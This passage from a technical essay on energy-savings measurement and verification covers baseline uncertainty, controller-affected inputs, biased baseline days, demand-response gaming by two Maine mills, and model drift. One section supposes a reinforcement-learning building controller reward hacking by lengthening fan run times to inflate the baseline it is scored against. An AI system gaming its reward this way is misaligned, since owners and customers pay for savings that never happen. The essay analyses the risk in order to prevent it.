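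For a daily model with a CV(RMSE) of 8.6%, a year of baseline data and ρ = 0.70, solving the formula for m gives the number of days of reporting-period data needed to reduce the uncertainty to 50%.

| Savings | Independent errors, 68% confidence | ρ = 0.70, 68% confidence | ρ = 0.70, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 days | 27 days | 75 days |
| 5% | 19 days | 110 days | 299 days |
| 3% | 52 days | 305 days | 830 days |

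With 2/n in place of 2/n′, the 110 days become 107. Halving the savings quadruples the time needed, because F is squared when the formula is solved for m. An engineer who ignored autocorrelation would stop after less than a fifth of the time needed.

The 27 days cover only the statistical error. Four weeks in July can't show what a controller does to the heating bill.

The formula also understates the uncertainty for very long reporting periods. As m grows, the calculated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but model error doesn't shrink, because every prediction shares it. If the baseline year contains only 64 independent days' worth of information, an error of about 8.6% / √64, or 1.1% of baseline energy, remains however long the reporting period is. At 90% confidence that is about 1.8%, more than a third of a 5% saving. This building then can't reach LBNL's "good" level of 25% without a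 better model or a longer baseline period, although according to the formula it would do so after a little over three years.

These limits matter for programmes that pursue small savings. An article in EVO's *M&V Focus Issue # 7* (2020) describes a commissioning programme run by ComEd, an Illinois electricity company, that identifies savings as low as 3% of a building's use. A saving that small is very uncertain in a single building. Across 100 buildings, independent errors largely cancel, which cuts the relative uncertainty of the average saving by a factor of ten, but a bias common to all the buildings remains. In the Berkeley Lab tests, the time-and-temperature regression over-predicted by a median of 1.3%, which would be more than 40% of a 3% saving.

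### Using the formula with a learned model

Gondian and Thiery describe applying the formula to any kind of model as standard industry practice today. A modeller can apply it to boosted trees, since it needs only a CV(RMSE), a value of ρ and a few counts. The reasoning behind the formula also holds for a learned model, because independent errors still cancel in the total and shared errors still accumulate. The formula's inputs and constant are less reliable than this reasoning when the model is learned.

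Suppose a model has partly memorised its training data, so that its CV(RMSE) is 3% there and 8.6% on hidden data. Using the 3% figure would reduce the 27 days in the table to about three. Memorising also tends to remove the runs of similar errors, which makes ρ too low. Errors on hidden blocks of weeks give better estimates of both CV(RMSE) and ρ.

The constant 1.26 is harder to correct. It reflects how much a fitted straight line would change if the modeller had used data from a different baseline year. The predictions of a tree or neural network can change much more, especially where data are sparse, and no one has derived an equivalent constant for these models.

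The formula seems to work fairly well for mildly non-linear models. SBW Consulting tested it on real monthly data with a four-parameter temperature curve. The formula gave a margin of 137,279 units, compared with 134,914 to 145,708 from three versions of a more direct method. The firm warned that some of this agreement was luck, because the formula's known shortfall for long reporting periods had offset another error.

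Hourly models are a bigger problem, and many learned baselines are hourly. LBNL notes that ASHRAE's formulation was developed with monthly models in mind. Going from daily to hourly readings multiplies m by 24, and only a larger CV(RMSE) and ρ can compensate. If the errors of consecutive hours had a correlation of 0.9 and this faded geometrically, errors a day apart would have a correlation of 0.9²⁴, or 0.08. But the model may be wrong about the whole week, or wrong at 8 a.m. every day. Those errors persist much longer than the formula allows for, so the margin comes out too small. SBW Consulting advises against trusting the correction for hourly data. A modeller with an hourly baseline can still add up its predictions and errors by day before calculating the uncertainty.

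### Bootstrap, Bayesian and conformal intervals

In a bootstrap, the modeller draws days at random from the baseline year, putting each one back, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some days appear several times and others not at all. The modeller refits the model to this sample and recalculates the savings, then repeats the whole process thousands of times. The range spanned by the middle 90% of the results is a 90% interval for the savings. The method works with any model that can be refitted automatically, although refitting a large neural network 10,000 times takes a lot of computing time.

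Drawing single days destroys their order and so hides the autocorrelation. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive days instead. SBW Consulting tried this on artificial data with moderate autocorrelation. The margin for the year rose from 240 units with single days to 319 with blocks of four days, then stayed about the same up to blocks of fourteen. ASHRAE's formula gave 392, which is too wide if the bootstrap is right. A likely reason is that only errors one day apart were significantly correlated in these data, so the correlation ended sooner than the geometric decay in the formula implies. In data with more scatter and longer-lasting autocorrelation, the two methods gave proportionally closer margins, at 3,271 and 3,513. SBW Consulting acknowledged that its bootstrap might contain a mistake.

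A Bayesian modeller starts with a range of plausible values for each coefficient and uses the baseline data to narrow it. They then draw thousands of coefficient sets from the narrowed ranges, predict energy use in the reporting period with each set, add simulated day-to-day noise, and calculate the interval from the resulting totals. Im and John Shonder proposed this in their 2012 paper, *Bayesian Analysis of Savings from Retrofit Projects*, because the simplified methods are exact only in the simplest cases. SBW Consulting was suspicious of one of the paper's examples, in which the Bayesian curve seemed to fit the data much worse than an ordinary one. Gondian and Thiery later found that the method was numerically unstable when it fitted ρ together with the other coefficients, as in their simulated house. They instead estimate ρ once, from the errors of an ordinary fit, and then hold it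 fixed, which they call "an engineering trick rather than a rigorous Bayesian treatment".

Conformal prediction suits learned models best in principle, because it doesn't depend on the model's internal form. The modeller holds out part of the baseline data, finds the margin that covers 95% of the model's errors on it, and applies that margin to new predictions. The coverage guarantee requires new data to behave like the held-out data, which is doubtful for energy readings that follow the seasons. The guarantee also applies only to the quantity the modeller tested. One baseline year has enough days to check daily coverage fairly easily, but it contains only one annual total. To get an interval for a year's savings, the modeller has to add assumptions about how daily errors accumulate, including how they are autocorrelated.

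Another option for linear models is to use Newey-West standard errors, which estimate the autocorrelation at several lags from the data instead of extrapolating from one lag. EVO's guide to uncertainty lists them as a remedy alongside the ASHRAE correction.

### A test on real buildings

To check whether 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, a researcher needs many cases where that value is known. In *Evaluation of Methods to Assess the Uncertainty in Estimated Energy Savings*, Touzani, Granderson and colleagues (2019) tested four baseline models on data from 69 commercial buildings. The models included daily and hourly versions, and both linear and more flexible forms. For each model, they calculated the uncertainty with ASHRAE's formula and with a cross-validation method, which splits the baseline data into five parts and predicts each part from the other four.

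Both methods tended to give margins that were too small, more so for hourly models than for daily ones. According to Gondian and Thiery's account of the results, the best method's 95% intervals for a year's energy use contained the true value only 71% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed, those intervals would have needed to be about 1.85 times as wide to reach 95%. Touzani and colleagues attributed the undersized margins to how the methods handle autocorrelation.

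The larger Berkeley Lab tests are consistent with this. The time-and-temperature regression had a median daily CV(RMSE) of 12.7%. With that value and an assumed ρ of 0.70, Guideline 14's formula gives a 95% margin of about 4% for a year's total. About half of the 441 buildings had errors of roughly that size or more, while the formula implies that one in twenty would. The comparison is rough because ρ differs between buildings, but a different ρ would not easily explain so large a gap.

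### The reply from simulated homes

In July 2026, Gondian and Thiery, of the French building research centre CSTB, suggested another explanation, that the buildings in the real-data tests may have changed between the training year and the test year. A new tenant or longer opening hours would push the total outside an interval that was correct for an unchanged building, and the researchers would count this as a failure of the statistical method.

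Gondian and Thiery therefore simulated buildings that they knew had not been altered. They took 3,000 homes from a French database of energy certificates, along with their floor areas, walls, windows and heating systems. They simulated each home under the weather from 2017 to 2022, using data from the nearest of 152 weather stations. Software generated random daily routines for the occupants, such as cooking, going to work and taking holidays. For each home, they fitted a baseline to each of the six years and used it to predict the other five, which gave 90,000 tests of each method.

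They compared seventeen combinations of baseline model and uncertainty method, all with daily data. The baselines ranged from a plain daily average, through straight-line and change-point models, to multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a machine-learning method that builds a curve in pieces, using the data to set where the pieces join. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true annual total for seven of the combinations.

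| Baseline model | Uncertainty method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with fixed heating and cooling thresholds | Newey-West | 96% |
| Change-point curve with sunshine | Bayesian, with autocorrelation | 94% |
| Change-point curve with sunshine | ASHRAE formula | 93% |
| MARS, temperature only | ASHRAE formula | 96% |
| MARS, temperature and sunshine | ASHRAE formula | 91% |
| MARS, temperature only | Cross-validation | 88% |
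| MARS, temperature and sunshine | Cross-validation | 85% |

Every figure is well above 71%. A method can reach high coverage by giving wide intervals, so the researchers also measured width. The linear regression with ASHRAE's formula gave intervals about 15% of annual use wide. The Bayesian change-point curve with sunshine gave intervals less than half as wide, and its coverage was still close to 95%. That difference could affect whether a customer can detect a 5% saving.

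The machine-learning baseline, MARS with sunshine, made the most accurate predictions, with an average error of 1.2% in the annual total, compared with 1.26% for the change-point curve with sunshine. But the intervals for MARS were too narrow with both methods, and Gondian and Thiery found neither method fully satisfactory. The cross-validation method, which they group with conformal prediction, doesn't include the factor of 1.26 or any substitute for it. This may partly explain its low coverage.

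The simulations show that the methods can work when a building stays the same and the model's errors behave simply. They don't show which of these conditions failed in the real buildings. ASHRAE's formula did well on average, but its accuracy fell quickly as autocorrelation rose, and most simulated homes had little autocorrelation. The average ρ was 0.31 for the linear regression and only 0.04 for MARS with sunshine, far below the 0.70 in the worked example. The simulator treated each home as a single zone and left out window opening, and the data excluded holidays. A model of an office block with several tenants and a badly tuned ventilation system could easily have more persistent errors.

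Gondian and Thiery acknowledge most of this. They present the simulations as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on clean artificial data can't be expected to work on real data. Passing is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on real data. They propose going back to the buildings that Touzani and colleagues used to find out what went wrong. They also leave hourly data and tree-based models to future work, so boosted trees, one of the most popular kinds of learned baseline, have no comparable result.

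The dispute over causes matters less to someone paying for savings than to statisticians. If real buildings often change from one year to the next, a 95% interval that allows only for statistical error will miss the true savings more than one time in twenty, even if it is calculated correctly. Until someone shows that intervals from a similar model have good coverage on real buildings, it is sensible to treat a reported interval as the minimum uncertainty.

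### How a higher savings estimate passes the test

A limit on fractional uncertainty can also lead a project to choose the wrong model. *Development and application of a machine learning supported methodology* (Gallagher, Leahy and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case at a biomedical factory in Limerick, Ireland. Engineers had adjusted the factory's air handling units to use less chilled water, and the researchers wanted to know how much electricity the chilled-water system had saved over 222 days.

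The paper refers to 20 baseline models but lists results for 16, made by training each of four algorithms on 15-minute, hourly, daily and weekly data. Savings estimates for the same measure and period ranged from 402,815 to 1,355,583 kWh. The model with the lowest error on hidden data, an hourly nearest-neighbour model with a CV(RMSE) of 11.23%, gave an estimate of 604,527 kWh with an uncertainty of 57% at 68% confidence.

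The researchers then applied IPMVP's criterion that savings should exceed twice the standard error of the baseline. This is nearly the same as Guideline 14's limit of 50% uncertainty at 68% confidence. Only the three models with the highest savings estimates passed.

| Model | Estimated savings (kWh) | Standard error (kWh) | Savings / standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, hourly | 604,527 | 345,010 | 1.75 | Fail |
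| Neural network, hourly | 1,145,835 | 460,412 | 2.49 | Pass |
| Neural network, 15-minute | 1,181,674 | 436,313 | 2.71 | Pass |
| Support vector machine, weekly | 1,355,583 | 563,795 | 2.40 | Pass |

All three had larger standard errors than the model that failed. They still passed because their savings were larger, and savings are the denominator of the fractional uncertainty. The standard error measures how widely a model's predictions scatter around the readings, while the savings depend on how high the predictions are in the reporting period. Adding an arbitrary 100,000 kWh to the nearest-neighbour model's adjusted baseline would raise its savings to 704,527 kWh and the ratio to 2.04, so the model would pass without being any more accurate.

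The ranking of the models is open to some doubt. Gallagher and colleagues hid readings at random instead of in blocks, which particularly favours a nearest-neighbour method. They also appear to have calculated standard errors by multiplying the typical error per interval by the number of intervals, as though errors never cancelled. If so, all the margins are too wide, and more models might have passed with a better calculation. Fixing both problems would not remove the bias in the test, because a higher savings estimate would still make any model more likely to pass.

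The same thing happens with models that are right on average. Suppose a measure really saves 5% of baseline energy in each of many similar buildings, and each estimate has a standard error of 3%. An estimate must exceed 6% to pass, so every estimate that passes is too high. If the errors are normally distributed, about 37% of the projects pass, with an average estimate of 8%. A programme that counts only these projects would overstate their savings by 60%. It would also reject the lower, more conservative estimates, despite IPMVP's principle that M&V should be conservative.

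Comparing savings with their standard error is still a reasonable way to test whether a measure had a detectable effect. To choose a model, the parties can set the limit in kilowatt-hours or as a percentage of baseline energy, since neither depends on the estimated savings. As another safeguard, Gallagher and colleagues choose the model by its error on held-out baseline data before the measure is in place, when no one can yet know which model will give the highest savings estimate.

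## How a controller can distort the baseline it is judged by

A baseline model can pass every test on held-out data and still lead to a wrong savings estimate once the new controller is running. The held-out data come from before the new controller was installed, when the old controls determined the water flows, fan speeds and room temperatures. If the model uses any of these as inputs, the new controller changes the model's predictions just by running the building.

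The argument against such inputs goes as follows:

1. A baseline has to predict what the building would have used without the measure.
2. The measure must therefore not change the model's inputs.
3. A controller changes many of the signals that a building records.
4. A model that uses those signals therefore answers a different question from the one in the contract.

A 2017 protocol from NREL, a US national laboratory for energy research, calls the adjusted baseline "a counterfactual". Statisticians who study cause and effect use the same concept, writing Y₀ for the energy a building would use on a given day without the measure and Y₁ for its use with the measure. The savings are Y₀ − Y₁. No one can observe both Y₀ and Y₁ on the same day, which these statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

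The same notation shows what goes wrong with inputs. Let f be a baseline model that predicts perfectly under the old controls. Let X₀ be the value an input would have had without the measure, and X₁ its value with the measure. The correct adjusted baseline is f(X₀), but the sensors record X₁, so the savings are wrong by

error in savings = f(X₁) − f(X₀)

For outdoor temperature the two values are the same and the error is zero. For a pump's flow rate they may be far apart.

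### Two numerical cases

A hypothetical office cools its rooms with chilled water. On a day when the outdoor temperature T is 30 °C, it would use 800 kWh under the old controls. One modeller adds the day's chilled-water flow F, in cubic metres, as an input to the baseline, while another adds the number of hours H that the fans run.

| | Flow as an input | Run time as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | E = 200 + 10T + 0.5F | E = 200 + 10T + 30H |
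| Input under the old controls | 600 m³ | 10 hours |
| Input under the new controller | 400 m³ | 14 hours |
| Metered use | 700 kWh | 800 kWh |
| True savings | 100 kWh | 0 kWh |
| Adjusted baseline from the recorded input | 700 kWh | 920 kWh |
| Reported savings | 0 kWh | 120 kWh |

In the first case, the controller saves energy by pumping less water. On baseline days, less flow went with less cooling and less electricity, so the model predicts lower electricity use, as if the building had needed less cooling. The prediction falls by 0.5 × 200 = 100 kWh, and the real savings do not appear in the calculated result.

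In the second case, the controller runs the fans more slowly for longer and uses as much energy as before. The model's figure of 30 kWh per hour comes from fans running at full speed, so four extra hours add 120 kWh to the baseline. The report then shows savings of 13%. If the new schedule had increased use to 850 kWh, the report would still show savings of 70 kWh.

Error statistics from the baseline period can't reveal either problem, because that period contains no days with the new controller. Both extra inputs would probably improve those statistics. Checking the range of the inputs may not help either. NREL recommends that each input's average in the reporting period fall within the range of the baseline data and within three standard deviations of its baseline average. A flow of 400 m³ would pass if the building had used that much on mild spring days, even though it is unusual for a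 day at 30 °C.

The flow model estimates how much electricity the building would normally use at a given flow, which could help an engineer find a worn pump. But it leaves out any savings that come from reducing the flow. In causal terms, flow is a mediator, a variable through which the measure affects electricity use, and adjusting for it removes that part of the effect.

### Putting the old value back

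The requirement that the measure not change any input is stricter than necessary. The formula only requires the modeller to use X₀, so an affected input does no harm if the modeller can work out what its value would have been under the old controls.

*Evaluating Consumption Effects of Intelligent Control Algorithms for District Heated Buildings* (Solonen, Häkkinen and colleagues, 2026) discusses several methods for estimating how a new controller changes consumption in buildings that get hot water from a central plant. Most of the researchers work for Danfoss Leanheat, which sells heating control for such buildings. The old controls usually set the temperature of the water going to the radiators according to the outdoor temperature, using a fixed rule called a "heating curve". If the old curve is known, an engineer can calculate the water temperature it would have produced on any day and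 convert the difference from the actual temperature into heat.

One of their formulas does this for space heating:

effect = (observed water temperature − heating-curve water temperature) / (heating-curve water temperature − indoor temperature)

The method restores the old water temperature but assumes that the indoor temperature is the same under both kinds of control. Solonen and colleagues acknowledge that the indoor temperature usually changes a little, and describe the resulting bias as quite small. They recommend the method only as a last resort, partly for other reasons.

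A rough calculation suggests that the bias can be large compared with the savings. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, the old rule sends out water at 40 °C and the rooms are at 22 °C. Assume that heat loss is proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, and radiator output to the difference between water and room temperature. A controller that lets the rooms cool to 21 °C then saves 1/22 of the heat, or 4.5%, and lowers the water temperature by 1.8 °C, to 38.2 °C. The formula divides 1.8 by 40 − 21 = 19 and gives savings of 9.6%, about twice the true figure. The calculation ignores sunshine and heat from people and appliances, so the error in a real building would differ.

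Solonen and colleagues prefer a method that avoids the problem by using two models. They fit the first to roughly one heating season before the new control system is installed, with only outdoor temperature and sunshine as inputs. They fit the second to a season afterwards and add indoor temperature as an input, so changes in indoor temperature affect only the prediction for the controlled building, as they should. The difference between the two predictions is the controller's effect. They left indoor temperature out of the first model because owners seldom record it before installing such a system. A modern office may have years of readings from hundreds of rooms, so its modeller has to leave them out of the first model deliberately.

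Nantum AI, another vendor, estimates the savings from its own controls by modeling a building with its old operating times. In *Physics-Infused Retrofit Isolation Measurement and Verification for AI-driven Energy Application*, Behjat, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe the controls, which choose when a building's cooling equipment starts, slows down and stops. Their software finds these times from the shape of the day's electricity demand. To estimate the savings from a better start time, it models the same morning with the building's previous start time. In a commercial building in San Francisco, they estimated total savings of 42,058 kWh a year, or 8.0%, with just over half coming from the start time.

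This gives the right comparison if the old start time is known. The start time is easy to establish when a timer started the equipment at 6 a.m. every day, and harder when an operator came in early before hot afternoons. Behjat and colleagues also describe their method as robust to changes in occupancy and temperature settings, but their case study doesn't test this because the true saving isn't known and so can't be compared with the estimate.

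Keeping an input that the controller affects can also be legitimate. An owner may not want to pay a vendor for making the rooms colder, and a baseline that includes indoor temperature excludes those savings, which can be large. In one group of buildings that Solonen and colleagues analysed, savings grew over the years mostly because of lower indoor temperatures. The contract should state whether such savings count, since baselines with and without indoor temperature can give very different results for the same building.

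### Safe and doubtful inputs

| Input | Can a heating or cooling controller change it? |
|---|---|
| Temperature, humidity and sunshine from a weather station | No |
| Hour, weekday, public holidays | No |
| Number of people, from door counters or entry badges | Hardly |
| Number of people, estimated from carbon dioxide | Yes, by changing the ventilation |
| Room temperatures | Yes |
| Temperature setpoints | Yes, if the controller chooses them |
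| Flows, valve positions, fan speeds, run times | Yes, directly |
| Yesterday's energy use | Yes, by saving energy |

A controller that changes ventilation can distort occupancy estimates based on carbon dioxide. This is easy to miss because occupancy itself seems unrelated to the controller. In steady conditions, indoor carbon dioxide above the outdoor level is proportional to the number of people divided by the flow of fresh air. If the controller cuts fresh air by 20%, this excess rises by 25%, and software that still uses the old airflow estimates 125 people in an office with 100. A baseline that adds 2 kWh per person per day then rises by 50 kWh a day.

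Forecasting models often take the previous day's energy use as an input because it usually improves the forecast. Suppose the baseline model is E = 320 + 0.6 × the previous day's use, and the building steadily uses 800 kWh a day until a new controller cuts this to 700 kWh. On the first day the model predicts 800 kWh, and the reported savings of 100 kWh are correct. On the second day it predicts 320 + 0.6 × 700 = 740 kWh, and from then on the reported savings are only 40 kWh a day. The modeller can avoid this by giving the model its own previous prediction instead of the meter reading.

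Whether an input is safe also depends on the energy-saving measure being evaluated. The New South Wales regulator IPART sets rules for savings certificates in its *PIAM&V Method Requirements* (2023), which notes that indoor temperature may be a better input than outdoor temperature for refrigerators in an air-conditioned building. That is reasonable if the project replaces the refrigerators. But if the project installs a new air-conditioning controller and its savings include the refrigerators' electricity, indoor temperature is no longer a safe input, because the controller can change it.

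Outdoor temperature can also distort the baseline if it comes from the building's own sensor. A sensor on the roof next to the cooling equipment's exhaust may read high when the equipment runs hard. Readings from a nearby weather station don't have this problem.

### What the rulebooks require

The usual definitions of an independent variable require it to affect energy use, but don't require that the measure leave it unchanged. EVO's public-comment draft defines one as a parameter "expected to change routinely and have a measurable impact" on energy use or demand. Chilled-water flow and fan run time both fit that definition, even if the measure changes them. According to EVO's *Release of the New IPMVP Core Concepts 2022* (2022), the review behind the current edition drew hundreds of comments, so the definition may have changed since the draft. A team working under the current edition should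 check its definition and any application guide that the contract cites.

IPART likewise requires the chosen variables to affect the equipment's energy use. If a project's regression misses the scheme's statistical thresholds, the project must improve the fit, for example by considering other variables. This is sound when a model has too few inputs, but in a building with many sensors, the variables that improve the fit most are often flows and run times, because they are closely tied to energy use.

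Bonneville Power Administration's *Regression for M&V* (2018) describes an independent variable as "explanatory or exogenous". In economics, "exogenous" means roughly that the variable comes from outside the system being modelled, so a controller's own run times would not qualify. Yet the guide's list of commonly used variables includes "equipment or appliances in use", which many efficiency projects change.

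NREL's protocol contains the most useful safeguards. It says the baseline data should not reflect the effects the evaluator wants to measure. For most commercial buildings, it says the candidate inputs are likely to be limited to heating and cooling degree days, which measure how cold or hot the weather was, and possibly occupancy. For factories, it suggests asking in interviews whether production has changed since the programme began and, if so, whether the programme had any role in the change. The same follow-up question would work for each input to a learned baseline.

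The protocol also warns evaluators against giving "too much control to a computer" when they choose variables. An automated search ranks inputs by how well they predict energy use in the baseline period, without information about which of them a future controller will change.

### When more inputs help

Vendors can reasonably reply that a baseline with only weather and calendar inputs is too noisy to reveal small savings. Bonneville Power Administration notes that leaving out explanatory variables typically introduces error.

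Leaving out an input can also bias the savings estimate. Suppose half the staff start working from home in the month the new controller is installed. A weather-only baseline would count the resulting drop in energy use as savings from the controller. NREL's protocol therefore calls for a model that includes every variable that affects energy use and is correlated with the programme, known in causal inference as a confounder. A modeller should adjust for confounders but usually not for mediators, the variables through which the controller affects energy use.

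Adding an input is clearly worthwhile when the measure can't change it, as is usually true of sunshine, school holidays and badge counts. If the controller might affect the input, the gain in precision has to outweigh the bias. Suppose adding an input reduces the standard error of a year's savings from 3% to 2% of baseline energy, but the controller's effect on that input shifts the baseline by b%. The typical total error is then √(2² + b²)%, which is less than 3% as long as b is below 2.2. An input that the controller barely affects can pass this test, but the run-time input in the invented office fails it because it shifts the baseline by 15%.

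In a programme with 100 similar buildings, random errors largely cancel but a shared bias doesn't, so the limit on b falls from 2.2 to about 0.22.

Carbon dioxide readings can cause both problems, because they track real changes in occupancy and also respond to the controller. A modeller can fit the baseline with and without them and compare the estimated savings. The choice matters little if the two estimates are close, but if they differ, the comparison can't show which is right, since a drop in carbon dioxide may come from fewer people or more fresh air. A separate count of people could distinguish between these causes.

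### Which days go into the baseline

A baseline with safe inputs can still be wrong if its data come from unusual days. This matters most for embedded baselines trained on days when the learning controller is off, such as the one in *From Data to Valves*. These baselines rightly exclude the controlled days, which contain the effect of the measure, but the remaining days may be unusual because of whatever caused the controller to be off. An operator may take over before a large conference, or the software may hand control back when the rooms become too warm.

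Suppose an office has 200 cooling days with the same weather. Under the old controls, it uses 800 kWh on each of 100 busy days and 700 kWh on each of 100 quiet days. The new controller saves no energy. It switches back to the old controls on 30 days, 24 of them busy and 6 quiet.

- The average use on those 30 days is (24 × 800 + 6 × 700) / 30 = 780 kWh, and this becomes the baseline.
- The controller runs on the other 170 days, 76 busy and 94 quiet. The building uses 126,600 kWh on them.
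- The baseline for 170 days is 170 × 780 = 132,600 kWh.

The report shows savings of 6,000 kWh, or 4.5%, from a controller that saved nothing. If the controller had saved 5%, the report would show 9.3%.

The error arises because the days differ in a way that the model has no data on. With a reliable count of people as an input, the model could learn separate values for busy and quiet days, and the 6,000 kWh error would disappear. The vendors' argument for more inputs is strongest in this case.

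If the controller instead hands back control on the hottest days, a model with temperature as an input can correct for some of the difference, but it still needs data from mild days. A boosted-tree baseline trained only on days above 28 °C will predict hot-day energy use at 20 °C and so greatly overstate savings in spring. LBNL's coverage requirement can detect this problem, but it would not detect the one with busy days in the example, because the model has no input for them.

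The bias can also go the other way. If operators mostly switch the controller off at quiet times, when a mistake would bother fewer people, the baseline is too low and savings look smaller than they are. Choosing the off days in advance, ideally at random, prevents both errors. A baseline from before the installation avoids this kind of selection, but it becomes outdated as the building changes.

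### Who gains from a high baseline

These errors can happen without bad intentions. An engineer adds flow because it improves the fit, and an operator takes over on busy days because the tenants complain. Accidental errors can raise or lower the reported savings, but incentives push them in one direction.

A small overestimate of the baseline can greatly increase the fee of a vendor paid a share of the reported savings. If the controller really saves 5%, a baseline that is 2% too high raises the fee by 40%. The vendor could produce an error of that size without falsifying any readings, by choosing between two defensible sets of inputs after seeing the results of both.

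The controller itself may have a similar incentive if its developers train it by reinforcement learning and reward it for beating the baseline:

reward = predicted baseline − metered use

In the office whose baseline model uses fan run time as an input, each extra hour raises the baseline by 30 kWh. If an hour at low speed uses 10 kWh, each extra hour increases the reward by 20 kWh even though the building uses more energy. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so the controller could settle on long run times without anyone planning it, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

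If the baseline depends only on the weather and the calendar, the controller can't change it, so it earns the largest reward by using the least energy, as the developers intended. This protection can fail if the system later retrains the baseline on days the controller has influenced. A simpler design leaves the baseline out of the reward and penalises metered energy use and discomfort directly.

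There seems to be no published case of a building's learning controller raising its own baseline in this way, so for now the risk is inferred from how such controllers learn. There are documented cases of people and firms doing so.

### Two paper mills in Maine

Demand-response programmes pay customers to use less grid power at certain times. As with efficiency projects, the payment depends on a baseline. In 2007, ISO New England, the region's grid operator, ran a programme that calculated a customer's first baseline from its average hourly use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on five business days. The operator then updated the baseline with later days, except weekends, holidays and days when it accepted the customer's offer to cut its use.

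FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) describes how Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill with its own generator, raised its baseline under these rules. (FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates US wholesale electricity markets.) On each of the five baseline days, the mill cut the generator's output by 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m. and raised it again just after 6 p.m. It bought the missing power from the grid for about $10,000 in total, so the baseline was higher than its normal use of grid power.

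The mill then offered a reduction on almost every working day, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The grid operator accepted almost all of these offers, so almost no new days entered the baseline, which fell only from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW in about six months. FERC concluded that electricity customers had paid $445,901 for reductions that never happened. The mill received $379,016 of this, about 38 times what it had spent on the extra power.

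Rumford Paper, a larger mill, joined the same programme. It usually met nearly all its power needs from its own generator, but FERC's investigators found that it cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 MW during the baseline days. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), an energy consultant proposed the plan, and the mill's managers repeatedly asked if it was legitimate before they agreed. The replacement power cost $120,000, which the mill expected to recover within a week. Customers paid $3.34 million for reductions that did not take place.

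The consultant's firm earned 5% of the revenue. FERC's enforcement staff recommended that it repay $166,841 and pay a penalty of $7.5 million. Both mills admitted the facts in their settlements but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

This was possible because the rule that excluded days with a real reduction from the baseline let the customer decide which days counted. Excluding those days is sensible, as is excluding controlled days from an embedded baseline. A controller that relearns its baseline from ten off days a year has a similar weakness, since ten days of unusually high use could inflate it. Inflating a full year of pre-installation data would take much longer and cost far more.

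FERC wrote in the Rumford order that "even rigorous measurement and verification programs may not stop deceptive conduct". A rule change ended Lincoln's payments well before any penalty. In February 2008 the programme's minimum offer rose from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour, and the grid operator accepted no more of the mill's offers. FERC opened its investigation the following month and settled with the mill eight years later.

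Two mills in one programme can't show how common such behaviour is, and they used generators rather than building controls. In a much larger case, FERC (2026) found in April 2026 that American Efficient had claimed credit for energy reductions "it played no role in producing". Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $722 million and the repayments to two grid operators at about $410 million before interest. The case shows how much money can depend on efficiency claims, but it offers little evidence about baselines because it was about who caused the savings.

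The risk also depends on who pays for false savings. In an ordinary performance contract, the building's owner loses money when the baseline is too high, and so has a reason to question it. In the demand-response programme, the mill and its consultant both gained while other electricity customers paid. With tradable savings certificates, the owner and the certificate provider may also both benefit from a high baseline. IPART requires an M&V professional to assess the baseline's variables and measurement period in a signed report before the project goes ahead, when the savings are still unknown.

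## Model drift and retraining

An M&V professional who approves a baseline before a project starts can only judge it against the building as it is then. Savings reports may continue for years, and the baseline's errors tend to grow as tenants, equipment and control software change. Machine-learning engineers call this model drift and usually respond by retraining the model on recent data. In a savings baseline, the recent data already include the effect of the energy-saving measure, so retraining can remove the savings from the estimate along with the drift.

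### Why the meter can't separate savings from drift

Let P be the baseline model's prediction. The reported savings are the gap between P and the metered use Y₁, and this gap has two parts:

P − Y₁ = (Y₀ − Y₁) + (P − Y₀)

Estimated savings are the model's predicted baseline energy use, P, minus the metered use after installation, Y₁. This difference equals (Y₀ − Y₁) + (P − Y₀), where Y₀ is the energy the building would have used over the same period without the efficiency measure. The first bracket is the true savings, and the second is the model's error, which grows as the model drifts. Because nobody observes Y₀ after installation, meter data alone can't show how much of the estimate is savings and how much is drift.

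Suppose that, regardless of weather, a building uses 1,000 kWh a day without its new controller and 900 kWh with it. The baseline model predicts 1,000 kWh, so the reports correctly show savings of 100 kWh a day. Later, the reported savings drop to 60 kWh a day. At least four changes could explain this drop.

| What changed | Use without the controller | Metered use | Baseline prediction | True savings | Reported savings |
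|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| The building slowly came to use more | 1,040 | 940 | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| A temperature sensor drifted | 1,000 | 900 | 960 | 100 | 60 |
| The controller lost some of its effect | 1,000 | 940 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| A software update made the controller save less | 1,000 | 940 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |

In the second row, tenants may have added screens and servers a few at a time. In the third, an outdoor sensor reads 2 °C too low in summer and the model adds 20 kWh for each degree, so the prediction falls by 40 kWh. In both cases the controller is working as well as ever, but a vendor paid by results would lose 40% of its fee.

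The last two rows have the same numbers but need different remedies. A controller usually loses effect because of a fault or habit that someone can correct, such as a sticking valve or a caretaker who keeps overriding the controller. An update is a decision by the vendor, dated in the release log, and it may leave the customer with a different measure from the one in the contract.

Telling the four apart takes records from outside the meter. Comparing the sensor with a weather station would expose the 2 °C error, and an inventory of equipment would show the new servers. Override and release logs cover the controller. The most direct evidence comes from days with the controller off, when the meter records Y₀ itself. (If the change is sudden and has an identifiable cause, such as a tenant moving out, the protocols treat it as a non-routine event and correct for it separately.)

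### How quickly an unchanged model ages

*Smart energy management as a means towards improved energy efficiency* (2018) is a study of a retailer's stores. It examines how many days of training data a learned baseline needs to be reliable and how long its predictions then stay accurate, since that determines how often the baseline needs updating.

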